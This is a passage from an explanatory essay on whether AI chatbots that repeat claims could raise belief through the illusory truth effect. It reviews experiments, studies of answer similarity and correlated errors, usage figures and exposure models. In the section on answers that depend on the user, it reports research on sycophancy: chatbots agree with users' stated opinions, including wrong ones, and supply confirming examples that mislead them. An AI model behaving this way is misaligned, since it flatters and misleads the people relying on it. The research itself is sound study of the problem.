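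A reader's attention during the first encounter may also matter. *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect* reports three experiments and finds that doing something else while engaging with repeated information can weaken the effect. Hassan and Barber, however, suspected that inattention during their own long, tedious sessions had made the effect larger. People may be most affected when they understand a claim without examining it, and may gain no familiarity with it if they are too distracted to take it in.

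### Claims that contradict each other

Udry and Barber proposed that repeating a topic is not enough if the message changes. There is no pooled estimate for this limit because Ye and colleagues excluded studies in which the second statement contradicted the first. Their average effect of 0.37 therefore applies only to claims that keep their meaning. A model that gave one answer about spinach and iron in March and the opposite answer in May would not produce the simple repetition that these experiments measure, however often it mentioned the topic.

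### Advertising and attempts to persuade

Unkelbach and Stahl found that people interpret ease differently when they are told that every statement they saw earlier was false. People might therefore be expected to stop trusting familiarity in places where most of what they read is advertising, but a milder and more realistic version of the manipulation did not have the expected result.

Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, showed 60 claims about invented brands to 527 people. For one group, 60% of the claims were labelled "Advertising" and 20% "Study". For the other group, these proportions were reversed. The remaining 20% had no label in either group. Both groups later rated repeated claims as truer than new ones, and the effect was about the same size in each, although the experiment was large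 enough to detect even a small difference. Surrounding a claim with advertising does not seem to make people discount its familiarity.

Repetition may provoke resistance when it looks like a deliberate attempt to persuade. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview where the founder of a microcredit system claimed one, three, five or seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty. More repetition made the claim more believable in itself, but it also made readers trust the speaker less and suspect that he was trying to persuade them, which reduced their belief. Readers could hardly miss the repetition within a single text, but repetition spread over weeks and different conversations would be much harder to notice.

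### Claims that go against a person's convictions

Strong convictions affect how much people believe a claim, but repetition may still increase that belief. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, ran two experiments in the United States. Participants answered questions about their views on climate science and read a list of claims. Fifteen minutes later, they rated the truth of repeated and new claims on a six-point scale. The main analyses included only people who accepted climate science, 47 in one experiment and 110 in the other.

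Participants rated claims that fitted climate science as more believable than sceptical ones. But repetition also raised the ratings of sceptical claims, from 2.88 to 3.37 in the first experiment (d = 0.42) and from 3.18 to 3.78 in the second (d = 0.49). The second increase moved the average across the scale's midpoint of 3.5, from the "false" side to the "true" side. Among the 36 people most alarmed about climate change, the average rating of sceptical claims rose from 2.97 to 3.50. Ratings also rose for claims participants themselves identified as sceptical.

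These results are evidence against the idea that conviction fully protects people, but it may still protect them partly. The effect sizes for claims that fitted climate science were larger, at 0.76 and 0.78. Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference in how much repetition increased belief in the two kinds of claim, but samples of this size could miss a moderate one. The second experiment also used only four sceptical claims, and each person saw two of them in advance. Some of the sceptical claims in the first experiment were true, so a person could come to believe them without rejecting any part of climate science.

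### The contrast problem

Nearly every experiment mixes old and new statements in the same list, which may make the effect larger than it would be elsewhere. Hassan and Barber say they chose a mixed list for this reason. If people judge how easy a statement feels by comparing it with those around it, a familiar statement will stand out among unfamiliar ones but not in a list where everything is equally familiar.

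The memory model that Fazio and colleagues used makes this explicit. It calculates a truth rating as

rating = T + M × (I − baseline)

where I is how familiar the statement feels, T is an average rating and M sets how strongly familiarity counts. The baseline depends on how familiar the previously rated statements felt and on what the person expected at the start.

Suppose, for illustration, that T is 4, M is 1, and familiarity is 0.7 for old statements and 0.3 for new ones. In a list with equal numbers of both, the baseline settles at about 0.5, so old statements get 4.2 and new ones 3.8, a gap of 0.4 points. If one group instead sees only old statements and another sees only new ones, their baselines settle at 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. Both groups then give ratings of 4.0, and the gap vanishes even though the old statements are as familiar as before. In practice a small gap might remain,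 because people's prior expectations would keep the baseline from adjusting completely.

Experiments of this second type could show how much of the effect depends on contrast, but there are very few. Of the 366 effect sizes in the meta-analysis, 361 compare old and new statements rated by the same people. The other five compare separate groups, and their average g is 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61. This is compatible with no effect or with one larger than the usual 0.37. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between the two designs, but with five effect sizes they could have detected only a very large difference.

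A claim would keep its advantage even if an AI model had made it familiar to everyone, because the effect depends on how familiar the claim is compared with other claims the same person judges. If every adult had read that microwaving spinach destroys its iron, that claim would still feel easier to process than the many unfamiliar claims about food each of them came across. The advantage would shrink only if most of the other claims they judged had become just as familiar, including the claim that microwaving does no harm.

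However, the effect would be harder to measure for a claim that everyone has already heard. Researchers estimate it by comparing people who have heard a statement with people who haven't, and here the second group would be empty. They could instead compare the claim with one that few people have heard, but then any difference in belief might come from differences between the claims.

In everyday life, people also rarely judge claims in lists. Someone deciding whether to microwave spinach considers a single claim, and nobody has established what they compare its familiarity with. It could be the other sentences in the same chatbot answer, or how easy such claims usually feel. If the estimate from separate groups is more accurate than the one from mixed lists, the average shift in the spinach example falls from 0.08 points to about 0.04. The shift would be 0.13 points at the upper end of the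 interval for separate groups, while at the lower end repetition would make people believe the claim less.

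## Do users of one model really get the same claims?

Two people who ask a chatbot the same question almost never get the same text, but they may well get the same claims. The AI hypothesis depends on whether the claims repeat, so the share of answers that match word for word is weak evidence for or against it.

Answers differ partly because language models produce text by random sampling. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word (or piece of a word), and the software draws one according to those probabilities. Suppose that after "Microwaving spinach" a model gives "destroys" a probability of 60%, "reduces" 30% and "preserves" 10%, and that the sentence always ends with "iron". About nine in ten answers would then claim that the spinach loses iron, in two wordings.

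Providers can change these odds. A setting called temperature, T, replaces each word's probability p with

p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all possible words).

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 raises "destroys" to 78% and cuts "preserves" to 2%. Another common setting, top-p, limits the choice to the most likely words, adding them in order until their probabilities reach a chosen total. A top-p of 0.9 excludes "preserves", so every answer claims that the spinach loses iron, though the wording still varies.

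The user's wording matters too, because "How do I get more iron?" and "Is my microwave ruining my vegetables?" call for different facts. If the chatbot searches the web, its answer depends on which pages come up that day. Many chatbots keep notes about a user from earlier conversations, so a vegan athlete and a pregnant woman may get different advice. When a provider replaces the model, the answer can change for everyone at once. The woman in the spinach example might have used one version in March and another in May.

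### Calculating a claim rate

The claim rate averages over all this variation. For a single model version, it is

claim rate = sum over wordings of (share of users who choose the wording) × (share of answers to it that make the claim).

The spinach example assumed a claim rate of 80%. Suppose that half of the people who want more iron from vegetables ask a plain question, and 90% of the answers to it mention microwaving. Another 30% of people ask for cooking tips as well, and 80% of their answers include the claim. The remaining 20% want a one-sentence reply, and only 55% of those replies have room for it. The claim rate is then

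0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.80.

A researcher who tested only the plain question would have reported 90%.

Counting claims this way makes sense only if a paraphrase can produce the illusory truth effect, and apparently it can. Ye and colleagues found an average g of 0.63 for gist repetition, compared with 0.36 for verbatim repetition. The difference was not statistically significant, and the gist figure comes from just 16 effect sizes, so there is no good evidence that paraphrases work better. But nothing suggests that a claim loses much of its effect when the wording changes, which fits the referential theory.

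### How similar are a model's answers to each other?

The best-known evidence that AI answers are alike comes from open-ended writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests from real chatbot users, such as one for a self-help motto, repeating each request 50 times per model. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two lists is near 1 when the texts mean almost the same thing and near 0 when they are unrelated.

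In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to different requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers to the same request, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Alibaba models produced the same motto word for word.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue that the comparison with unrelated requests is too easy. Any two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will score far above 0.2 even if their ideas differ. The researchers therefore looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same request, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on how the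 researchers sorted answers into ideas.

The models still seem to repeat ideas, though less than the contrast between 0.8 and 0.2 suggested. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase variety, which is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object that the original study had no human answers to compare with. People have likened time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that often does so may reflect what people write. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers, but suspected that chatbots had written most of the ones they received.

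*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026), a later study, includes a small comparison with human answers. It used 390 requests in 13 languages that volunteers had already answered for a public dataset, usually three people per request. The researchers then collected 50 answers to each request from each of 23 models.

| Two answers to the same request from | Average similarity |
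|---|---|
| the same model | 0.857 |
| two different models | 0.750 |
| two different people | 0.657 |

In all 13 languages, answers from one model were more alike than answers from different people. Answers from two models were also more alike than those from two people, except in Basque. The models wrote about four times as much as the volunteers, which could have distorted the comparison. But the gap barely changed when Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and counted shared sequences of letters instead.

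The like-for-like comparison is between different models and different people. But the contrast between 0.857 and 0.657 may be more relevant to the AI hypothesis, because someone who repeatedly consults one chatbot might otherwise have asked several people. The evidence covers only models that anyone can download, so it does not directly apply to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

These similarity scores don't measure how often answers make the same claim. "Microwaving spinach destroys its iron" and "Microwaving spinach preserves its iron" would probably score as very similar, although they contradict each other. Schaeffer and colleagues came closer by having a language model record what each of 750 answers from 15 models compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. Answers about time were unusually uniform, and across all 12 topics tested, the most common idea accounted for about 48% of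 the answers that the language model could classify. Asking for something less predictable reduced this to about 35%, so even a small change in the request can make an idea appear less often.

Jiang and colleagues deliberately left out requests with a single valid answer, so their results don't measure how often users get the same factual claim. A model that gives the same metaphor or motto every time has failed to be creative, because many others would be just as good, but a reliable model should give the one right answer to a question about spinach and iron every time.

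### Facts and advice

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) comes closest to measuring claim rates. It splits free-text answers into claims and groups those with the same meaning, which avoids the problem with similarity scores. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises such claim-level work as finding that newer models gave more varied claims than older ones, but less varied claims than a web search. Someone who switched from search results to AI answers would therefore tend to see a narrower range of claims.

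In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 270 requests for advice about digital security and privacy from real chatbot conversations and put each one to five models ten times, with the same wording each time. They used the default settings, which included web search for the three commercial models, so the answers could differ because of random sampling or, for those three, because of the pages found.

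For each question, the researchers selected the sentences that addressed it and used another model to judge whether those in one answer supported or contradicted those in another. By this measure, the models answered between 89.6% and 97.4% of the questions consistently. The threshold was lenient. A question passed if its average score over all 45 pairs of answers was above 0.5, so some pairs could still conflict. When asked whether HTTPS, the secure version of the web's protocol, makes a site safe, Claude Opus 4.7 listed two guarantees in one answer, encryption and a check on the site's domain. In another answer, it described encryption as the only guarantee.

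Meta's Llama 4 was the most consistent of the five models but gave the worst advice on average, so consistency was not a sign of quality. A model can have a high claim rate for a false claim as well as for a true one.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, switched off random sampling and varied only the wording. They paraphrased factual and mathematical questions with a language model's help, checked that each paraphrase asked for exactly the same thing, and gave every version to 13 models. They graded the answers to the factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Their mismatch rate is the share of questions for which the grade for the original wording differs from the most common grade across all wordings.

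On TruthfulQA, one of the question sets, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the mismatch rate reached 23% for a small model in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. It was 14% for the largest Qwen 3 model in the study and 9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Most people now use newer models than these, and bigger models were generally more consistent, so the rates for current chatbots may be lower.

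These rates measure changes in whether answers were marked correct, so they can miss changes in the claims themselves. If a model named Sydney as Australia's capital for one wording and Melbourne for another, both answers would be marked incorrect and would not count as a mismatch. The rates are therefore better evidence of how consistently users get a true answer than of how consistently they get a particular false one. The mismatch rate also excludes occasional disagreements. GPT-4.1's marks differed for at least one wording on 21% of TruthfulQA questions, more than twice its mismatch rate.

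In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as gun control and the US trade deficit. To vary the user, they included a description of one of 100 fictional Americans in each request. The answers for different people had an average similarity of 0.86, though individual models ranged from 0.67 to 0.91. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the Hivemind papers, which used a different embedding model. The models were most consistent about the trade deficit, which has an official figure, and least consistent about changes in housing costs.

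Some of this variation came from random sampling. To estimate how much, Banyas and colleagues asked each model one question about genetically modified food 100 times with the same fictional person. For 20 of the 25 models, answers to different people varied more than answers to this one person. But when the researchers compared only the names in the answers, such as those of agencies and organisations, this was true of only 14 models. So the models may have changed the emphasis for different people more than the facts. For example, when asked whether the US–Mexico border is secure, Qwen3-Max began with law enforcement for some people and with the length of the border for others. The comparison is rough because the control covered only one topic and one person.

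### Lists that never repeat and names that do

AI product recommendations can differ almost every time while much of their content stays the same. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* reports a test by Rand Fishkin of the market research company SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai. They had 600 volunteers run 12 prompts nearly 3,000 times in total on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI. The chance of getting the same list of products or brands twice was below 1 in 100, and closer to 1 in 1,000 for the same list in the same order.

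Yet in some categories, including hospitals and consumer brands, the leading names appeared in 60% to 90% of the answers. The volunteers also wrote their own requests for headphone recommendations. The requests had little wording in common, but most of the answers included brands such as Bose, Sony, Apple and Sennheiser.

A calculation shows why both results can be true. Suppose a model chooses from ten brands and includes each one in 80% of its lists, independently of the others. Two lists agree about a given brand if both include it or both leave it out, which has a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. They agree about all ten with probability 0.68¹⁰, or about 2%. Nearly every pair of lists would differ, even though the claim that a given brand is worth considering would have a claim rate of 80%.

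Two factual answers with ten or twenty claims each will seldom contain exactly the same set, even if most of the claims appear most of the time. In the SparkToro test, answers were more stable in small markets, where there were few names to choose from. Answers to a factual question may also be more stable when only a few are plausible.

### Answers that depend on what the user believes

An average over all users can hide large differences between groups. Chatbots tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) give the example of someone who thinks films are getting longer and asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot will probably agree, but it will probably also agree with someone who thinks films are getting shorter. Batista and Griffiths cite a study of seven model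 families in which users' simple statements of opinion, such as "I believe the answer is X", led models to agree with a wrong answer 64% of the time on average.

When users disagree, a sycophantic chatbot won't give them all the same claim, but each user is more likely to get the same claim again. Suppose half of a chatbot's users think films are getting longer, half think they are getting shorter, and every user asks about it twice. If the chatbot always agrees with the user, half of the users get "longer" twice. If it picks one of the two answers at random each time, only a quarter do (0.5 × 0.5). The claim rate for "longer" is 50% in both cases, so the claim rate alone doesn't determine how often one person gets the same claim. With the sycophantic chatbot, repetition could strengthen both opinions without changing the average opinion.

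Batista and Griffiths derive a similar result for evidence. They imagine a rational person who has seen some data, d₀, and tells a chatbot which hypothesis, h*, seems right. A sycophantic chatbot then provides a new example, d₁, that it has chosen to fit h*, and the person mistakes this for independent evidence. Averaged over many such people and examples, the probability that they give to any hypothesis h stays the same:

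average of P(h | d₀, d₁) = P(h | d₀).

As a group, they have learned nothing from the chatbot, but each person who keeps receiving examples that fit the same h* grows more confident in it.

To test this, they asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, with a chatbot supplying further sequences. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might then receive 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule and so can't reveal the mistake. Of the people who got random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with no special instructions about which sequences to choose. The unmodified chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one told to confirm their guesses.

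Participants in this experiment saw new examples that looked like evidence, rather than a repeated claim, so the experiment did not measure the illusory truth effect. It does suggest that a chatbot behaving as it ordinarily does can keep giving people material that supports what they already think. A chatbot that remembers users' opinions might do this across many conversations, even if users never restate them.

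A chatbot can be sycophantic only if the user hints at an opinion. Someone who asks how to get more iron from vegetables, and has never thought about microwaves, gives no such hint. Claim rates are therefore likely to vary least between users on questions where they have no opinion. Repetition may also influence these users most, because they are likely to know little about the subject.

### Would switching to another model help?

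Someone who doubts an answer can ask a different company's model. This works best if the two models make unrelated mistakes, but they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models had answered about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. If they had chosen among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time.

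The other leaderboard covered 349 models, and most of its questions had ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors, but so did some with no known connection. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

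Two models can share wrong answers more often than random choice would predict simply because some wrong options are chosen more often than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore used a stricter baseline for 38 models on ten sets of questions. For each pair, the baseline accounted for how often each model was wrong and how often the other models chose particular wrong answers. On average, pairs still shared wrong answers more often than this baseline predicted. But even when two models agree only because a wrong answer is a common one, a user who asks both still sees the same false claim twice.

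Tieman and Markou also tested whether models that write similar answers to open-ended requests, as in the Hivemind research, tend to make the same factual errors. After controlling for model capability, they found no clear relationship. The similarity scores for metaphors and mottos are therefore a poor guide to which models would repeat each other's false claims.

Switching models can still help. Suppose a second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and that 60% of its wrong answers on those questions match the first model's. A user who received a false claim from the first model would have a 30% chance (0.5 × 0.6) of getting it again from the second, and a 50% chance of getting the correct answer. If the second model chose at random among three wrong options, the 30% would fall to about 17%. Agreement is probably lower than 60% in ordinary conversation, where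 wrong answers aren't limited to three options. The lower figure on the leaderboard with more options supports this.

More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. As models improve, someone who asks a second model should get fewer false claims, but those that remain may be more likely to match the first model's.

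## How often would one person meet the same claim?

The average chatbot user probably meets any given factual claim much less than once a year, because people ask about so many different things. Someone who asks about a topic is much more likely than other users to meet the same claim about it again. The audience is also so large that even rare repetitions could affect millions of people. Any estimate depends partly on assumptions, because companies publish how many people use their products and what for, but not how often one person gets the same claim.

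### How many people get AI answers?

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, but the number of distinct people is probably smaller. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, OpenAI's researchers explained in a 2025 footnote that they counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie. Someone who had two accounts, or who used ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop without logging in, could therefore count twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way, and there is no reliable public estimate of the number of distinct people.

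An outside estimate of a slightly different measure is similar in size. The market research firm Sensor Tower put the ChatGPT app at one billion monthly users in June 2026, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

Google shows AI answers to even more people, many of whom may never have opened a chatbot. Its AI Overviews, summaries that appear with ordinary search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. But the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found that only 18% of the Google searches it studied in March 2025 produced a summary, as Fortune (2025) reported. The share may well have grown since then.

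Google's chatbot, Gemini, passed one billion monthly users in October 2026, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo also cites estimates by Comscore, an audience measurement company, that ChatGPT's share of prompts to seven AI assistants in the United States fell from 70% in January to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not publish the size of its panel. If the estimates are roughly right, an error that only ChatGPT makes now reaches a smaller share of AI users than it did in January, though different models often make the same errors.

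These audiences overlap, and some figures are weekly and others monthly, so adding the figures would not give the number of people who get AI answers.

### What do people ask about?

*ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that about one in five consumer messages to ChatGPT now seeks information. Another 28.1% ask for practical guidance, which covers how-to advice, tutoring, and questions about health and fitness. A question about getting more iron from vegetables would probably count as practical guidance, so both categories are relevant to how often one person would meet the same claim.

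OpenAI produced these figures by having a language model classify a million messages a month. The sample leaves out business accounts and people who don't let OpenAI train its models on their conversations (Rijo 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). An earlier OpenAI study sorted messages differently and got a similar total, with 49% of them asking for information or advice (United Nations University, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*).

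In mid-2025, ChatGPT had a little over 700 million weekly users, and TechRadar's *Google should be worried* reports that people sent it about 2.5 billion prompts a day. These older figures work out to roughly 25 prompts per user per week. If nearly half of those prompts ask for information or advice, the average user gets about 12 such answers a week, or roughly 600 a year.

The average user would get a particular claim once a year if about one in 600 of all these answers included it. Few claims are that common. Stock advice such as "drink plenty of water" is the most likely to be, because it fits many different questions, while a claim about microwaved spinach fits very few.

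News is a smaller use of chatbots. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people used them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% called them their main source. The figures come from an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. News from chatbots was trusted by 20% of all respondents and 44% of those who used chatbots, so the people who get AI news are more inclined than average to believe it.

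In the 27 markets where the survey asked, 4% of all respondents, including those who never use chatbots for news, said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. Only 9% of respondents in those markets used chatbots for news, so about four in nine of these users say they regularly click through, though they may be overstating it. A click can also add a repetition if the original article makes the same claim.

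### How could someone meet a claim again?

A claim that someone has read in an AI answer could reach them again in several ways:

- They ask the chatbot again, or ask it something related. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time, but also for a wider range of tasks. More use does not have to mean more repetition.
- The chatbot repeats the claim in a follow-up answer. Asking follow-up questions was the most common way to use chatbots for news in the Reuters Institute's survey, at 42% of users.
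- They search the web, perhaps to check the answer, and an AI summary makes the same claim. In August 2025, 95.3% of ChatGPT users also visited Google, according to Search Engine Land's *Nearly all ChatGPT users still rely on Google*.
- They use another product built on the same model. A supermarket's recipe assistant and a fitness app might both run on Gemini without their users knowing it. Companies that build on Google's models used them more than four times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier.
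- Someone else passes the claim on. A colleague might mention it, or a journalist might repeat it in an article. About a fifth of ChatGPT requests are for help with writing, and some of the resulting text goes to other people, including people who don't use chatbots.

Several of these encounters together might also look like agreement among independent sources, which could raise belief for a reason other than familiarity.

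Follow-up answers are probably the most common of these routes, but repetition within one conversation may not matter much. Short gaps between repetitions usually strengthen the effect, but they also make the reader more likely to notice that the chatbot is repeating itself. A reader who met the claim again weeks later, through a friend or a website, would find it harder to connect the two encounters.

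Repetition may make people more willing to pass a claim on. In *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation*, Vellani, Zheng and colleagues (2023) showed 160 people 30 statements about health, half of them false. The participants then saw these statements mixed with 30 new ones. They rated how true each one was and how much they wanted to share it with people who might do a similar task the next day.

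On a 100-point scale, willingness to share averaged 41.0 for repeated statements and 38.8 for new ones. For false statements, it rose with repetition from 25.8 to 27.8. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, in which 100 people chose general knowledge statements for an imaginary Twitter account.

People also rated repeated statements as truer, and this accounted statistically for the whole increase in sharing ratings. But the same people gave both ratings in one session, so the analysis can't prove that higher perceived truth caused the higher sharing ratings. Nobody posted anything on their own account. If the ratings translated directly into posts, people who had seen a false health claim before would share it about 8% more often. That would slightly increase the number of second encounters, but it would not make a claim spread widely by itself.

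### From average encounters to repeated ones

A simple model can turn an average number of encounters into the share of people who meet a claim more than once. Let m be the average number of times a person meets the claim in a year, from any source. Suppose that everyone is equally likely to meet it, and that one encounter does not make another more likely. The number of encounters per person then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent events, which gives

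share who never meet the claim = e^(−m)

share who meet it exactly once = m × e^(−m)

share who meet it at least twice = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m).

| Average encounters (m) | Never | Once | At least twice | People, out of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.005% | 60,000 |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 9.0% | 0.5% | 5.6 million |
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26% | 317 million |
| 3 | 5.0% | 14.9% | 80% | 961 million |

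The last column shows how many people meet the claim at least twice. When m is small, their share is close to m²/2, so if people meet a claim a tenth as often, about a hundredth as many meet it at least twice. At the earlier estimate of 600 relevant answers a year, the claim would have to appear in one of every 6,000 of those answers for ChatGPT alone to produce an m of 0.1.

Double counting users makes the estimate of repeat exposure somewhat too low. If the 1.2 billion users are one billion people, the same answers go to fewer people, so each meets the claim more often. An m of 0.1 becomes 0.12, and the number who meet the claim at least twice rises from 5.6 million to 6.6 million.

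The assumption that everyone is equally likely to meet a claim matters much more. Suppose the average is still 0.1, but a tenth of users meet the claim once on average and the others never meet it. Then 26% of that tenth meet it at least twice, which is 2.6% of all users, or about 32 million people. The number could be at most 60 million, if everyone who met the claim met it exactly twice.

For very common claims, uneven use instead lowers the share of users who meet the claim at least twice. If half of users meet a claim six times on average and the other half never do, the average across all users is three, but only 49% meet it at least twice, compared with 80% if everyone is equally likely to meet it.

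For a narrow claim, nearly all the repetition may come from uneven use. The spinach example assumes that 200,000 of the 800,000 people who get the claim meet it again, because people who ask about iron keep reading about it and some ask again. If each of those 200,000 meets it just once more, that makes a million encounters, or about 0.0008 per ChatGPT user. If those encounters fell at random among the 1.2 billion users, only about 420 people would meet the claim twice.

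Among people who have already met a claim once, a better formula for the share who meet it again is 1 − e^(−r), where r is their average number of further encounters. The assumption that a quarter of them meet it again implies that r is about 0.29. Researchers could estimate r by following people who had asked about a topic, which would be much easier than tracking a claim through the whole population.

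The model treats all encounters in a year alike, but the illusory truth effect weakens with time, so two encounters eleven months apart might add very little to belief in the claim.

### How many people would change sides?

The average effect in the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues was g = 0.37. If ratings follow a bell curve and half of a group would lean towards "true" without repetition, a shift of 0.37 standard deviations would raise that share to about 64%. Of the 5.6 million people who meet a claim at least twice when m is 0.1, at most about 800,000 would lean towards "true" because of the repetition. With the uneven use described above, the number would be at most about 4.6 million of 32 million.

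These are upper bounds because most experiments calculate g from each person's average rating of many statements. A person's ratings can vary from one statement to the next for reasons unrelated to repetition. Averaging cancels out much of this variation, which makes the standard deviation smaller and g larger than they would be for a single claim.

The health experiment by Vellani and colleagues shows how much this could matter. Repetition raised the average truth rating from 56.8 to 60.5, and each person's average covered 30 statements of each kind. The standard deviation of these averages was about 9.5, so d was about 0.39. To estimate the standard deviation for a single statement, let b be the spread between people's general tendencies to answer "true", and w the spread of one person's ratings from statement to statement. Then

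standard deviation of an average over n statements = √(b² + w²/n).

Vellani and colleagues do not report b and w, but values of 8 and 28 would give a standard deviation of 9.5 for an average over 30 statements. The standard deviation for a single statement would be 29.1, about three times as large. With that spread, the same gap of 3.7 points would be only 0.13 standard deviations, and it would raise the share of people who lean towards "true" from 50% to about 55%.

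The 64% is an upper bound for the average experiment, not for every claim. In the online experiment by Henderson and colleagues, the gap in the immediate test was about half the standard deviation of single ratings, which would raise 50% to about 69%. People who meet a claim many times would also shift more than a single repetition suggests. But repetition would move fewer people if nearly everyone already accepted or rejected the claim.

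### Would the scale be new?

ChatGPT is not the first service to reach so many people. Google's web search had nearly 5 billion users in 2025, according to the Independent on Saturday (2025), several times as many as ChatGPT has now. ChatGPT also handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes an interview with the head of ChatGPT's consumer product.

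Older media can also repeat a particular claim to the same person far more often than a chatbot is likely to. A chatbot usually brings up a claim only when someone asks about something related, but a television advertiser can pay to show the same sentence every evening for months. Pupils read a textbook's claims, hear them from a teacher and revise them for an exam. This is how generations of pupils learned the false claim that different parts of the tongue detect different tastes. For a claim like that, m could be well above 3.

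Wikipedia is more like a chatbot because it covers nearly every subject and people consult it when they have a question. Everyone who opens an article in a given language at the same time also sees the same text, so its claim rate can be higher than any model's. But a reader who notices an error on Wikipedia can correct it for everyone, and the page's history shows what changed. A user who points out a chatbot's mistake usually corrects it only in that private conversation.

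A traditional search engine reaches more people than Wikipedia, but it mainly shows links to pages by different authors. Two people who search for the same thing may read different pages, and one person may open several that disagree. AI summaries change this by giving an answer above the links. In Pew's data, just over a quarter of searches with a summary ended without a click on a link, compared with 16% of searches without a summary. The summaries may not have caused this difference, because Google may produce them mainly for questions that need only a short answer.

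AI models are new in that they write answers on almost any subject for a very large audience, and that these answers also appear in other companies' products and other people's writing. A model could repeat thousands of claims, each to a small number of people, whereas an advertising campaign repeats a few claims to the same people many times.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 systematic errors and the average user meets each one 0.01 times a year. Each user would meet about ten false claims a year. Only about 60,000 of 1.2 billion users would meet any given error twice. Across all 1,000 errors, there would be about 60 million such cases, or one for every 20 users. A survey about any one of these claims would almost certainly miss the effect.

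## Does a claim repeated by a chatbot gain belief as a laboratory statement does?

A chatbot probably makes a claim seem truer by repeating it, but no known experiment has measured the effect. Nothing in the laboratory findings suggests that familiarity stops increasing belief when the claim comes from a chatbot. But a chatbot's answer can also convince people the first time they read it, because they trust the source or find the reasons persuasive. Recent studies have found large effects from both trust and persuasive reasons, and these could easily hide an effect of repetition.

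### How does asking a chatbot differ from taking part in an experiment?

In a typical experiment, people read statements they did not ask for, without a source or reasons, and nothing depends on whether they believe them. The woman in the spinach example wanted an answer, had some trust in the chatbot, and might change how she cooks. The chatbot might also have explained its answer.

Because she asked the question, she was probably more attentive than someone sorting trivia into topics. Distraction can weaken the illusory truth effect, so her attention might strengthen it. But she is also more likely to remember in May that the chatbot told her this in March. Someone who knows why a claim feels familiar has less reason to take that feeling as a sign of truth. If she trusts the chatbot, though, she may treat the memory itself as a reason to believe the claim.

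The user's question also matters. Judging whether a statement is true when first reading it weakens the illusory truth effect, and someone who asks whether microwaving destroys iron is judging the claim from the start. Someone who asks for a week of lunch ideas and reads the same claim in passing is more like a study participant who sorts statements by topic. Repetition should therefore increase belief more for claims a chatbot mentions in passing than for its answers to direct questions.

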